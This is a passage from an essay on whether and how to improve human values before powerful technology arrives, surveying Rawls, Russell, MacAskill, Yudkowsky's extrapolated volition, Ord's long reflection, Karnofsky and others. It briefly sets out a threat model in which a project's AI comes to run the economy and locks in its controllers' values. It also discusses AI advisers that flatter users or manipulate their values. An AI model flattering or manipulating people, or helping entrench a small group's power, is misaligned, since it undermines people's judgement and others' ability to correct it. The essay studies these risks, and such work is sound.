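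Edelman and colleagues want institutions to use what they call thick models of value, which record why something matters to people as well as what they choose. An assistant with such a model might find that a user who asks about health wants energy and joy more than the longest possible life. The model would also limit what counts as a value, perhaps by excluding anything that people want only as a means, or by requiring evidence that they have relied on the value in real situations. Edelman and colleagues think this could help distinguish progress from mere change. A list of preferences can show that people once accepted slavery and later rejected it, but it contains no reason to think the later view is better.

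This approach accommodates Tom better than standard economics does. Edelman and colleagues object to treating every rule that people follow as a private taste. Someone may vote without expecting to gain anything, because they ask what would happen if everybody stayed at home. But Edelman and colleagues also discuss tests for whether a rule deserves respect. One is whether people could justify the rule to one another, which Tom would find difficult.

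Better information also may not change what institutions do. A company could know exactly what its users value and still earn more by keeping them scrolling. Edelman and colleagues name such incentives as a cause of the problem and propose new economic mechanisms and faster democratic regulation. They say the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples, so it has much less evidence behind it than the 500-person trial it builds on.

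### Reasons that other people could accept

Political philosophers have long argued that people should be able to justify rules to one another. John Rawls gave an influential version of this idea, which he called public reason, in his 1993 book *Political Liberalism*. He thought that free people who reason carefully will still end up with different religions and moral philosophies. He therefore argued that when they decide fundamental questions, such as who may vote or which freedoms the constitution protects, they should offer reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens.

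Suppose the cloning bill raises such a question, perhaps whether people have a right to decide how to have children. Tom could argue that cloning endangers children or threatens their standing as equals. He could not base his argument on scripture, or on a conviction that others have no reason to share. Rawls later allowed people to bring in their religious or philosophical reasons, as long as they also gave good enough public reasons in due course. Rawls meant the duty to give public reasons to be a moral one, so the law would not stop Tom from speaking or voting as he liked.

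Public reason filters preferences, but not by whether they depend on outcomes. A citizen who argues that everybody should have an equal vote, even if this leads to worse government, is giving a public reason. Rawls also counted utilitarianism among the philosophies that people may reasonably reject, so Ana couldn't defend licensing just by saying that only total welfare matters. She would have to appeal to something her opponents also value, such as children's health.

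The rule might also encourage Tom to hide his reasons, and he already talks about sick children when they aren't his real reason. Rawls expected people to offer only public reasons that they sincerely believed were sufficient, but this is hard to check. A parliament could follow the rule, have a more civil debate and vote as it would have anyway.

Thomas Nagel proposed a different test in a 1987 article, *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*. He argued that a belief may be good enough to live by but not to impose on others. If you want the state to act on your belief, you should be able to show others your grounds for it, so that they can judge for themselves. If they still disagree, you should be able to explain where they went wrong without assuming that you are right.

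A health official can do this for a vaccine by publishing the death rates and pointing out an opponent's arithmetic mistake. Tom can't do it so easily, because Ana has seen everything he has seen. If his only explanation is that she fails to notice that cloning is wrong, he has assumed the point in dispute. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected to Nagel's argument, saying that people who act on a belief rely on its truth, not on the fact that they hold it. Nagel gave up the argument in his 1991 book *Equality and Partiality*, though he went on defending limits on what a state may impose.

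Nagel's test tends to favour whichever side wants less coercion. That seems fair in Tom's case, since a ban would threaten couples with punishment and he can't name anyone it would protect. It seems less fair in the abortion dispute, because one side thinks the law is failing to protect someone from being killed, so leaving people free to choose is not a neutral compromise.

Rawls took the US Supreme Court as his model of public reason. Such courts decide cases for countries with hundreds of millions of people, and their judges have to justify rulings by law, not by their own religion. This shows that public reason can work in a large country when a few trained people must publish their reasons. Voters are in a very different position because they mark a secret ballot and don't have to give reasons.

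### Living together without agreeing

Rawls hoped that citizens with different philosophies could still share some principles of justice. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues think that societies hold together without agreeing on basic values. They reject the assumption that people would agree if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability. They think this assumption underlies proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, which would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. They prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing a huge quilt from mismatched pieces.

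In this picture, the stitches are conventions, laws and institutions. Drivers with nothing else in common obey the same traffic rules. Legislators from hostile parties follow the same procedures, and someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because the trial was fair. People also comply out of habit or self-interest, or because the state forces them to, as when the US government enforced school desegregation. Leibo and colleagues would apply the same approach to AI systems. Communities would adapt the systems they use to their own norms, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share control over how the systems behave.

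The results from Dallas fit this view fairly well. Even after a weekend of careful discussion, Democrats and Republicans remained more than 3 points apart on protecting immigrants who arrived as children, and most of the change in their views on immigration faded within a year. But they had only a weekend, so the results can't show that people with unlimited time and information would still disagree.

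Leibo and colleagues go further and treat standards of evidence as cultural norms like any other. They accept that better information can settle some disagreements, but they generally reject the distinction between fact and opinion. This is a poor basis for policy on the river, because the solvent will reach the village regardless of what the town accepts as proof.

A patchwork in which each province decides for itself could make Tom's preference easier to live with. His province might ban cloning while Ana's licenses it. This would satisfy someone who only wanted to live in a community without clinics, but Tom objects to cloning wherever it happens, and he will campaign against the clinics next door. Leibo and colleagues expect such conflicts, noting that environmental groups also seek rules for people who don't share their priorities. They want courts, legislatures and negotiation to keep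 these conflicts peaceful. Those institutions can settle whose view prevails in the neighbouring province without anyone deciding whether Tom is right.

Leibo and colleagues offer an argument, not trial results, but the institutions they describe have held together societies of hundreds of millions of people, far more than a trial with 500 volunteers can test. Those institutions have also kept some very unjust arrangements in place, because a society can be stable when the people it harms are too weak to disturb it. The villagers downstream might at least sue the town or block the road, but people who will be born in 2150 can't do either.

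## Why improve values before powerful technology is deployed, and not after?

A society can live with poor values for a long time if its descendants can correct them. People born in 2150, for example, could repeal the cloning bill even though they can't vote on it now. Some writers think a powerful enough technology could take that ability away, so they want value improvement to come first. Value improvement is a deliberate attempt to make people's values, or their readiness to act on them, better by some stated standard. Others would rather wait, because later generations may have better tools and fewer prejudices.

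### Power without kindness

A century ago, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane published an optimistic forecast of what science would do for human happiness. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) replied in *Icarus* with a gloomier one, which makes four main claims.

1. Science gives people in power more ability to do what they already want.
2. It doesn't make them kinder or better at controlling themselves.
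3. What organised groups mostly want is to beat other groups.
4. Science therefore does harm for as long as they go on wanting this.

To support the third claim, Russell pointed out that two football teams would score far more goals if they took turns to shoot, but nobody suggests this because the point is to win. He thought big businesses behaved the same way, and that rival oil companies could have made more money by combining but preferred to compete. In an early version of the mismatch argument, he also compared people to dogs, which overeat because their wild ancestors needed a fierce hunger.

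The third claim is too strong, because rival governments have cooperated when it suited them, for instance to eradicate smallpox. But the argument holds without that claim. If power grows while values stay the same, a cruel or reckless ruler can do greater harm, even if most rulers are neither. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January. In a passage quoted by Quartz, he expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubts that its social and political systems are mature enough to use it.

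Russell saw a difficulty with using science to make people kinder. He imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap all the world's rulers on the same day and inject them with a drug that makes them benevolent. But the physiologists would have to take the drug first. Otherwise they would rather earn titles and fortunes by making army recruits more ferocious. If only kind people would spread kindness, a greater need for kindness doesn't make people more likely to spread it. Russell hoped that one country, perhaps the United States, would conquer the rest and slowly become less tyrannical, but he wasn't sure that this would be better than the collapse of civilisation.

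### When a mistake can't be undone

Russell also expected physiologists to learn how to control emotions. A ruling class could then give its own children a temperament for command and workers' children a temperament for obedience, and socialist speeches would have no effect. He was describing what people now call value lock-in, where one set of values keeps control of the future and can no longer be revised.

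The argument from lock-in has three premises: some technology will let whoever controls it keep their values in force indefinitely, those values will be the ones they hold when it is deployed, and those values may be bad. If all three are true, improving values beforehand could affect everything that follows, and it would be impossible to improve them later.

The first premise requires a reason why anyone could lock in the future now when earlier conquerors and prophets failed. Past regimes changed because rulers died, heirs disagreed, enemies invaded, or an invention upset the balance of power. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) lists developments that could remove these causes one by one, including institutions run by AI, immortality, the power to design new beings, technology too advanced for further surprises, a single dominant power, and weapons that favour defence over attack. For example,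 an immortal ruler would need no heirs, and an AI that administers a constitution could apply it in exactly the same way for thousands of years.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a later essay in the same series, describes how lock-in could start in a company or a government project, so it might happen without a tyrant.

1. A project builds an AI far more capable than any person.
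2. Somebody has to decide whom the AI obeys or what rules it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own board.
3. Such systems soon do nearly all of the economy's work.
4. For a time, the board can decide what happens to the rest of the world. It might give that power away, but this would also be the board's decision.

A country with a short lead could also make it permanent by seizing unclaimed resources in space, since the sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

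None of this has happened, and estimates of the risk are guesses. Stephen Clare, writing for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the whole world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. David Althaus, who studies risks of extreme suffering, thinks a weaker lock-in is much more likely, perhaps above 1%. In his scenario, a totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controls a significant part of the future but not all of it. He points out that autocracies already cooperate with each other and produce perhaps a fifth of the world's income.

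The risk of lock-in is also a reason to prevent lock-in itself, which may be easier than improving anyone's values. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with an interim agreement, started negotiating a permanent one after five years and brought it into force four years after that. Because the first agreement was temporary, other countries found it easier to join the United States in the project. If every big decision about a new technology expired unless renewed, there would be less need to improve values quickly. But an expiry date is useful only if the people in charge respect it, which depends partly on their values.

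### Wrongs that nobody notices

Locking in today's values would do little harm if they were nearly right. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives two reasons to think they aren't.

The first reason is that almost all earlier societies practised slavery, torture, conquest or systematic discrimination, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were good. The Romans were proud that, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people. The present generation is very unlikely to be the first to get everything right, especially since its parents grew up with racial segregation.

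The second reason is that a society can go wrong in many ways at once. Suppose you are 95% sure that each of 15 practices, such as imprisoning so many people or giving so little to the world's poor, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 questions are independent, your confidence that none of the practices is a catastrophe should be

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

which makes it slightly more likely than not that at least one is. Williams thinks this is conservative, because some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. Punishments can't be both far too harsh and far too lenient. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance that one of them was real would be 15 × 5%, or 75%.

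The result depends heavily on the confidence assumed for each practice, though. At 99%, the chance that all 15 are acceptable rises to 86%. The questions may also be linked in the opposite way, since someone with sound moral judgement would tend to be right about all of them. The calculation usefully shows how small doubts add up, but it can't measure how likely a hidden catastrophe is. The historical record seems the stronger of the two reasons.

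Williams assumes that there are moral facts that a society can be wrong about, but people who reject this can still use most of his argument. MacAskill suggests that they can replace the idea of a correct moral view with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. A hidden catastrophe would then be something people would be horrified to find they had been doing.

It is less clear what to do about a wrong that nobody has identified. Caution doesn't help much, because both permitting a practice and discouraging it could be mistakes. If a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, the United States has allowed the equivalent of about a million murders a year through abortion. If it has no such right, about a million women a year disrupt their lives to have babies they did not plan, partly because their culture has taught them that they should. Similarly, if killing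 a pig is a hundredth as bad as killing a person, slaughtering 100 million pigs a year is as bad as killing a million people.

Williams therefore wants societies to find their mistakes sooner and be able to fix them quickly, rather than to teach people a particular set of values. Finding mistakes takes science as well as philosophy. For example, a philosopher may know that killing conscious beings is wrong, a scientist may know that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer may know how to make a net that spares them, but the dolphins benefit only when fishermen learn all three. To fix its mistakes quickly, a society needs savings, laws that are easy to change, and even towns where people could manage without cars. He thinks this is worth sacrifices as large as those people make in a war, such as accepting a lower standard of living to pay for research and education.

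He also gives an example of a society that nearly did the opposite. In 1861, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and ruled out further amendments on the subject. The states did not ratify it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong.

A hidden wrong is equally urgent before and after a new technology arrives, so this argument alone doesn't show that values must be improved before deployment. The reason to do it by then is the risk of lock-in. But the same blind spots would affect anyone who tried to improve people's values today, and Williams admits that the measures he suggests could prove to be wrongs that later generations have to reverse.

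### Is survival enough?

Someone who accepts all this might still say that humanity should first make sure of surviving and think about its values later. MacAskill argues against putting all the effort into survival. He uses a simple model,

expected value of the future ≈ *S* × *F*

where *S* is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that destroys nearly all future value, and *F* is how good the future would be on average if it does. He measures *F* as a share of the best feasible future, meaning one that would result if things went better than in 99.99% of the possibilities. As an illustration close to his own views, he puts *S* above 80% and *F* below 10%. The table takes 80% and 10% as the starting point.

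| Change | *S* × *F* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 |
| **Survival rises by 10 points** | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.09 |
| **Quality rises by 10 points** | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |

The same ten-point rise does eight times as much good when it goes to quality (0.08 against 0.01).

The comparison assumes that both changes are equally easy, but MacAskill thinks work on quality may be 10 to 100 times less tractable. If the effort that would raise survival by ten percentage points raised quality by only one, the result would be 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, slightly less than the 0.09 from improving survival. He also guesses that quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected, so extra work on it should achieve more, and that the two factors roughly cancel out. He concludes that the two kinds of work deserve priority "in the same ballpark", a much weaker conclusion than the table suggests.

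The model also assumes that every possible future can be placed on one scale, and that a guaranteed future worth 10 is as good as a 10% chance of one worth 100. It leaves out any effect that today's choices have on survival in later centuries. It also assumes that the average surviving future is better than extinction, because otherwise raising the chance of survival would do harm.

It also treats *S* and *F* as separate, when they are probably linked. In an example from MacAskill, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would reach 19% of the best feasible future. A badly run one has a 38% risk and would reach 1%. Averaging the two gives the familiar 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*. But suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe that was about to happen. Catastrophe is 19 times as likely in the badly run world, so there is a 95%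 chance that they saved that one, and the future they saved has an expected value of only 1.9% of the best feasible one. Preventing the catastrophe therefore achieves about a fifth of what the 10% average suggested.

The low figure for *F* is the most important number and the hardest to check. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare a near-perfect future to an island a ship is trying to reach. The ship will probably get there if the island is large, if the crew navigates well, or if small boats can search separately. They think the island is small and people probably won't steer towards it. A society could abolish poverty and disease and still miss most of what was possible, for example by mistreating conscious machines or wasting the resources of space.

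If people who survive will work out what is good and do it, *F* might already be 0.9. Raising survival by ten points would then add 0.09 and raising quality by ten points only 0.08, so concentrating on survival would make sense. The argument therefore depends on whether later people will correct their own values. Many who want to wait believe that later people will.

A better future may also not require better values. MacAskill suggests other ways to improve the future, such as preventing a few people from seizing power, deciding what rights digital beings should have and making rules for outer space. He wants AI systems to have good values, but thinks committing today to a particular vision of the future would be a great mistake.

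### Leaving the question to wiser people

That warning is also the main reason for waiting. If a Victorian government had found a reliable way to improve its subjects' values, it would probably have used it to make them more loyal to the empire. Two proposals would leave the biggest questions open until people, or machines acting on their behalf, can answer them better.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the first, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. A very capable AI would carry it out in four steps.

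1. The AI starts with what people want now. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his words and frustrate his wish.
2. The AI predicts what each person would want with better information, clearer thinking and more of the character they wish they had. It also predicts how their wishes would change if they spent a long time learning from one another.
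3. It compares the predictions. Where most people's wishes would agree, and the AI is confident of this, it has a reason to act. Where they would conflict, it leaves things alone.
4. It acts on the agreed part. Yudkowsky wanted it to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. He also meant the procedure as a starting point, which people could replace if that was what their improved selves wanted.

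If Tom would still object to cloning after learning everything and talking to Ana for years, their wishes would conflict and the AI would leave the matter alone. That would favor whichever side the existing law supports, because the law would stay in place. Leibo and colleagues, who see society as a patchwork, doubt that predictions of what people would want after such learning and discussion would agree on much. Nobody knows how to make these predictions either, so the proposal describes a goal more than a method.

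The second proposal, the long reflection, leaves the thinking to real people. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known account of it in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and similar disasters to a very low level and keeps it there. Then it spends as long as it needs working out what kind of future would be best, while avoiding irreversible steps such as redesigning human nature. It acts on the answer only after that. Ord expects most people to carry on with their lives while the debate continues.

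The Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so a delay of a thousand years for debate would use up less than a thousandth of one per cent of that time. MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible form of what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they are. In such a state, the risk of catastrophe would be low, many moral views could flourish and people would make big decisions thoughtfully. Ana and Tom could both support this without agreeing about cloning.

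AI might also make waiting more productive. An AI adviser could point out contradictions in someone's views, find the best opposing arguments or work out what a principle implies. MacAskill hopes AI could help people become more curious and enlightened, but also sees a risk that they will use it to lock in what they already believe, or that it will spread catchy falsehoods. If Tom asked for help with his views on cloning, a good adviser might ask why he doesn't object to identical twins, while a flattering one would help him write a better speech. Tom might well prefer the flattering adviser, which would give a company that wanted to keep him as a customer a reason to offer it.

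### What reflection might not change

Waiting helps most if bad values come from ignorance or haste. Althaus thinks two of the worst kinds of bad values don't. One is malevolence, which includes sadism, spite and psychopathy. Some cruel people wish they were different, but others approve of their cruelty and see sympathy as weakness. Knowing more would only help this second group be cruel more effectively. The other is ideological fanaticism, whose followers treat doubt as treason. A fanatic might refuse to take part in a long reflection, or take part only to defeat the other side.

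Althaus worries about these people more than about selfish ones because they can want others to suffer. A selfish person who would cause suffering as a side effect may agree to avoid it in return for something else, but someone who wants the suffering itself is much harder to bargain with. In a pilot survey, Althaus found that 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Agreeing with a survey statement is weak evidence that someone would act on it, and a pilot can't show how common the view is. But the result suggests that the wish to punish isn't limited to a few sadists.

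Yudkowsky's plan has some protection against this, because the AI acts only where people's wishes agree, and most people would object to being tortured. That protection disappears if a single ruler decides whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Cruel and fanatical people may also be more eager than others for that kind of power. Althaus's objection is therefore most serious when combined with the risk of lock-in, and it gives a reason to keep such people out of power even if nobody can reform them.

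The starting point could affect the result even among people of goodwill. Suppose each generation of children adopts whatever view most adults hold. If 55% of adults begin by thinking that animals matter, all of their children will think so, and so will every later generation. If only 45% do, the view dies out. In this example, a small improvement in values beforehand would decide the outcome. Real societies depend less on where they begin because dissenters can win people over, but only if they are allowed to speak.

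Somebody also has to decide who takes part. The town upstream could hold its own long reflection and debate for a century without hearing from the village. Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of the people alive at the time, so animals and future generations would count only if those people came to care about them.

The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested that the help people get from AI could damage their values. He argues that moral feelings may be like a machine-learning system that works well on examples similar to its training data but fails on unfamiliar ones. An AI that sincerely tried to help might produce arguments that are wrong but irresistible, or offer pleasures more addictive than any existing game. People's approval of the result would then be weak evidence that it was good. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on AI to improve moral judgement, whether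 before or after a powerful technology arrives. But it is a better argument for introducing AI tools slowly than for trying to finish improving moral judgement without them.

### Will anyone be willing to wait?

A long reflection also requires the world to change very little while it lasts. Hanson fears that cultures left to themselves may drift towards harmful values, but he still thinks the long reflection is a bad idea. Ordinary choices about work, technology and family life add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. To prevent such changes for centuries, a world government would have to interfere in people's lives far more than it would to prevent nuclear war. It might never give up that power, and people would do their moral thinking under its supervision.

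Supporters could answer that only a few steps, such as settling other star systems, need to wait. That would require much less control, but it would not prevent most of the gradual changes Hanson describes. Wei Dai also warns that if many companies and countries have their own AI systems, each will have an incentive to use them to shift other people's values in its favour, so a period meant for reflection could turn into a competition in persuasion.

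Even a modest slowdown met resistance in 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of several leading AI companies supported Amodei's call for one, but President Trump rejected it and China responded with hostility. Forethought is more hopeful about such agreements in the long run, because leaders who are already on top have a lot to lose from rapid upheaval. A country is also better off with a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie than with an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. But a rival could still gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and centuries of restraint are much more to ask for than a slowdown of a few years.

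There may not be much time left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He called for a slowdown that might gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, mainly to make AI systems safe, though he thought it would also allow more public debate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still described a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. As a first concrete step, his company, Anthropic, won't use any new model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises this step as far too small. Amodei's sense of how long is left is one person's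 judgement, and his company has a stake in the answer, but it is hardly in his interest to say that his own industry should slow down.

Moral attitudes have usually taken much longer than a year or two to change. Campaigners in London founded a society against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament passed the law abolishing slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, 46 years later. Ireland voted to relax its abortion ban in 2018, 35 years after two thirds of voters put the ban into the constitution. Faster changes may not last. The opinions on immigration that shifted over a weekend in Dallas had mostly shifted back ten months later.

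Schools and public debate have time to make a difference if powerful AI is 30 years away. If it is two years away, no campaign could change a whole population's values in time, so any effort would have to concentrate on the few hundred people who run governments and AI companies. Like Russell's plan to inject the world's rulers with benevolence, this would require the people carrying it out to have good values already.

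## Who decides what counts as an improvement?

Suppose an ethics course led Tom to judge bills as Ana does. Ana would call this an improvement. Tom would have called it corruption before the course, but he would be glad of it afterwards. If the course had instead led Ana to judge bills as Tom did, the verdicts would be the same with their roles reversed.

| Change | Judged by the person's old values | Judged by their new values |
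|---|---|---|
| **Tom comes to think like Ana** | Worse | Better |
| **Ana comes to think like Tom** | Worse | Better |

The circularity problem is that people have to judge a change in values by some set of values. If they use their old values, they will approve only of changes they already favoured, and if they use the new ones, almost any change will pass.

People can't easily settle this question from history, because they would see progress in it even if there were none. Suppose values changed at random, moving one step in either direction each generation. The typical distance between two generations' values would grow with the square root of the time between them, so people four generations back would typically be twice as far from present views as people one generation back. Whichever way values had moved, people looking back would see their ancestors' views slowly approaching their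 own.

### Was ending slavery an improvement?

Nearly everyone today thinks abolishing slavery was an improvement, which makes it a useful test for any standard of better values. The standard should explain why abolition was an improvement without relying only on the fact that people now approve of it.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, abolition was an improvement because slavery had been wrong all along. In principle, this gives a standard for improvement that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it would have been little help to someone in 1800 trying to work out which side was right, since slavery's defenders quoted the Bible as confidently as its opponents did. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the strongest objection to realism is that it doesn't explain how people could come to know the moral facts, though he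 adds that mathematics raises a similar puzzle. Sauer's later book *Moral Teleology* (2023) argues that realism can't account for moral progress at all. It attributes progress to cultural evolution and to institutions that store improvements and pass them on. That may explain how opposition to slavery spread and lasted, but people still need a reason to call the result better.

Another answer is to judge people by their own considered judgments, the ones they hold after careful thought. A slaveholder who also believed that all men are created equal was failing by his own standard, and abolitionists often said so. But he could resolve the conflict by rejecting equality instead of slavery. Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, a leading defender of slavery, did this in 1848 when he told the Senate that it was an error to say all men are created equal.

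Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, propose judging how people reach their moral views while leaving open what those views should be. If a society chose reliable judges by whether they gave the right answers, someone would already have to know the answers, and someone else would have to check that person. Schaefer and Savulescu therefore start from an early paper in which Rawls defined competent judges without mentioning their conclusions, and they adapt his definition into six standards. The table applies each standard to slavery.

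| Standard | What it requires | How it might count against slavery |
|---|---|---|
| **Logical competence** | Seeing what your views imply and where they conflict | A believer in equality has to explain why some people are born slaves |
| **Conceptual understanding** | Being clear about what a moral idea covers | Someone who values liberty has to say whose liberty they mean |
| **Empirical competence** | Knowing the relevant facts and weighing evidence well | It is false that some races are naturally fitted for slavery |
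| **Openness to revision** | Being willing to change your mind after careful thought | A defender who loses the argument doesn't just carry on |
| **Empathetic understanding** | Grasping what an experience is like for someone else | A slaveholder imagines having his own children sold |
| **Avoiding bias** | Ignoring whatever isn't morally relevant | Skin colour and the owner's profits stop counting |

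The obvious objection is that careful reasoning from bad moral beliefs can lead to bad conclusions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to return his friend Jim, a runaway slave, to Jim's owner, but his sympathy for Jim stops him. If Huck had reasoned more carefully from what he had been taught, he might have dismissed his friendship as a bias and turned Jim in. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that such reasoning would improve only Huck's logic. They argue that if he also knew more about race, understood what Jim would suffer and questioned what his neighbours believed, he would probably reject what he had been taught.

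Schaefer and Savulescu also argue that removing a contradiction is progress even if people are no more likely to drop the false belief than the true one. Suppose a man holds two contradictory beliefs about slavery, one true and one false. If he drops one at random, he has a 50% chance of ending up entirely right, which was impossible before. But on average, half of his beliefs on the subject are still true. And if he drops the true one, he may treat the people he has enslaved worse than before. So a lot depends on whether people tend to drop the false belief. Schaefer and Savulescu see no reason to expect systematic errors once bias is under control, but slaveholders had a large financial interest in keeping the false belief.

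Schaefer and Savulescu's account of bias also has trouble with slavery. If bias means counting something that isn't morally relevant, someone has to decide what is relevant, and the standard is no longer neutral. In their neutral version, people are biased only when they count something they themselves consider irrelevant. But then a man who sincerely believed white people were superior would not be biased. The two say that such thoroughgoing racists are rare today, but such people were not rare in 1850.

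Similarly, they require empathy, which means understanding what others feel, but not sympathy, which includes wanting to relieve their suffering. They leave sympathy out because it would build a moral view into the procedure. A slaveholder could therefore understand Jim's misery perfectly and give it no weight. If they also required wider sympathy, the test would rule out slavery much more reliably, but they would have to admit that it favours some values from the start. That seems acceptable, since hardly anyone would defend indifference to suffering as an equally good starting point.

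The standards don't settle the cloning debate, even when they include sympathy. Tom could know the facts, reason well, feel for the couples and still vote no. Whether he is biased depends on whether the way a child is made matters morally, which is what he and Ana disagree about.

### Predicting what will look wrong

A standard for judging past changes would be more useful if it also showed which present views to doubt. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky describes "future-proof ethics", his term for trying to make decisions that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his choices if he had learned and reflected more. He compares morality to taste in art, which he considers subjective, though he thinks people can talk sensibly about better and worse taste.

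His method has three parts. He derives moral views from a few well-examined principles rather than from intuitions about particular cases, which tend to follow the norms of the time. He weighs everyone's benefits and harms on one consistent scale, so that enough small benefits can outweigh any harm. And he counts every being that can feel pleasure or pain. Together these suggest that later generations will find factory farming among the hardest practices to forgive, since billions of animals live in terrible conditions.

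The approach has some historical support. Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832 and held similar principles, opposed slavery, favoured equal rights for women and wanted to decriminalise homosexuality. But we may remember Bentham partly because his views prevailed. James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge of the next generation who was also a utilitarian, attacked John Stuart Mill's case for the equality of women. Systematic thinking also doesn't guarantee a good forecast, since a devout scholar in 1400 who reasoned carefully from a few principles he was sure of would have predicted a more devout future.

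Critics told Karnofsky that his idea was circular, because people today naturally prefer today's attitudes. He answers that he means only changes that "improved" morality, and that each reader can decide which changes those are. He expects the acceptance of homosexuality to seem like more than a random shift to most people, and says he has nothing to offer anyone who disagrees.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* worried that Goodhart's law would apply if a society aimed at whatever sounds and feels good to people. An extreme case would be a drug that made everyone approve of whatever their government did. Karnofsky replied that he asks what he would think after particular kinds of learning and reflection, rather than planning simply to defer to his future self. Nobody would count taking the drug as learning or reflection of that kind. This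 is a good answer, but it makes his approach another procedural standard. As with Schaefer and Savulescu's, people with different starting points may reflect well and still disagree.

### The power to shape values

C. S. Lewis thought that who chooses the standard for improvement matters more than the standard itself. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others. Each generation has some power over the next. If one generation learned to give its descendants any values it liked, everyone born later would be subject to its power, and a small group within that generation, whom Lewis called the conditioners, would choose those values.

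Lewis accepted that parents and teachers have always shaped children's values, but he thought they used to hand on a morality that bound them too, like grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners, who would choose which values people have, would be more like a poultry-keeper, who makes birds "thus or thus for purposes of which the birds know nothing". They could not appeal to duty in making that choice, because they would also be deciding whether people should have a sense of duty. He concluded that only belief in an objective moral law, binding on rulers and ruled alike, could prevent such power from being tyranny.

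Carlsmith takes the worry seriously, partly because he thinks advanced AI could put some living people in roughly the conditioners' position. He agrees that losing sight of objective morality would be terrible if it exists. But he calls the rest of the argument a scare tactic. Even if life without objective morality would be frightening, that does not show that objective morality exists. Ordinary parents who doubt moral realism would also count as tyrants by Lewis's reasoning, since they too pass on values they have chosen.

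Carlsmith thinks Lewis overlooks the difference between changing a person and influencing which people come to exist. Suppose you can create either Alice, who cares only about making paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and will be glad to be alive. If you create Bob, you haven't broken into Alice's house and altered her brain. Bob still thinks and chooses for himself, even though you knew what he would choose. In Carlsmith's view, freedom isn't a fixed quantity that you use up on Bob's behalf, so he is as free as someone whose character came from chance. (Whether people made unable to do wrong would still be free, as the philosopher John Harris has asked, is a different matter.)

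This argument is persuasive about Bob, but it doesn't show that the conditioners are harmless. Carlsmith himself imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. This still looks like tyranny, even though nobody's brain has been altered and nobody complains.

He also rejects the argument that people can't appeal to duty when deciding whether to keep their sense of duty. People who could make themselves love cruelty can refuse because of what they love now, without needing an outside authority. That explains how conditioners could keep their morals, but it also means they would judge new values by their old ones. A slaveholder could have used the same reasoning to decide whether to let his children become abolitionists.

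Carlsmith relies on ordinary moral rules for influencing people who already exist. It matters whether someone agrees to be influenced, understands what they are agreeing to and can refuse, and also how they are influenced. He would be happy for someone to offer him thought experiments, but not to adjust his brain directly. He makes an exception for defending others. If a Nazi is about to kill five children and you could stop him only with a dart that makes him permanently kind, you may fire it. This exception doesn't cover firing it at a peaceful neighbour who collects paperclips, however strange you find her values. Being right doesn't entitle anyone to brainwash people, so these rules would hold even if moral realism were true.

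### When nothing weeds out the bad changes

Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, has a different complaint about reformers. He argues, mostly in *Yay Adaptivist Activists* and *We Need Elites To Value Adaption*, that they can ruin a civilisation by persuading people, without controlling anyone.

1. Cultures evolve somewhat as species do. Habits compete within each culture, and whole cultures compete with each other. Competition between cultures matters more in the long run.
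2. A few centuries ago, there were many separate cultures. They changed slowly, their surroundings changed slowly, and those with harmful values tended to die out or lose ground.
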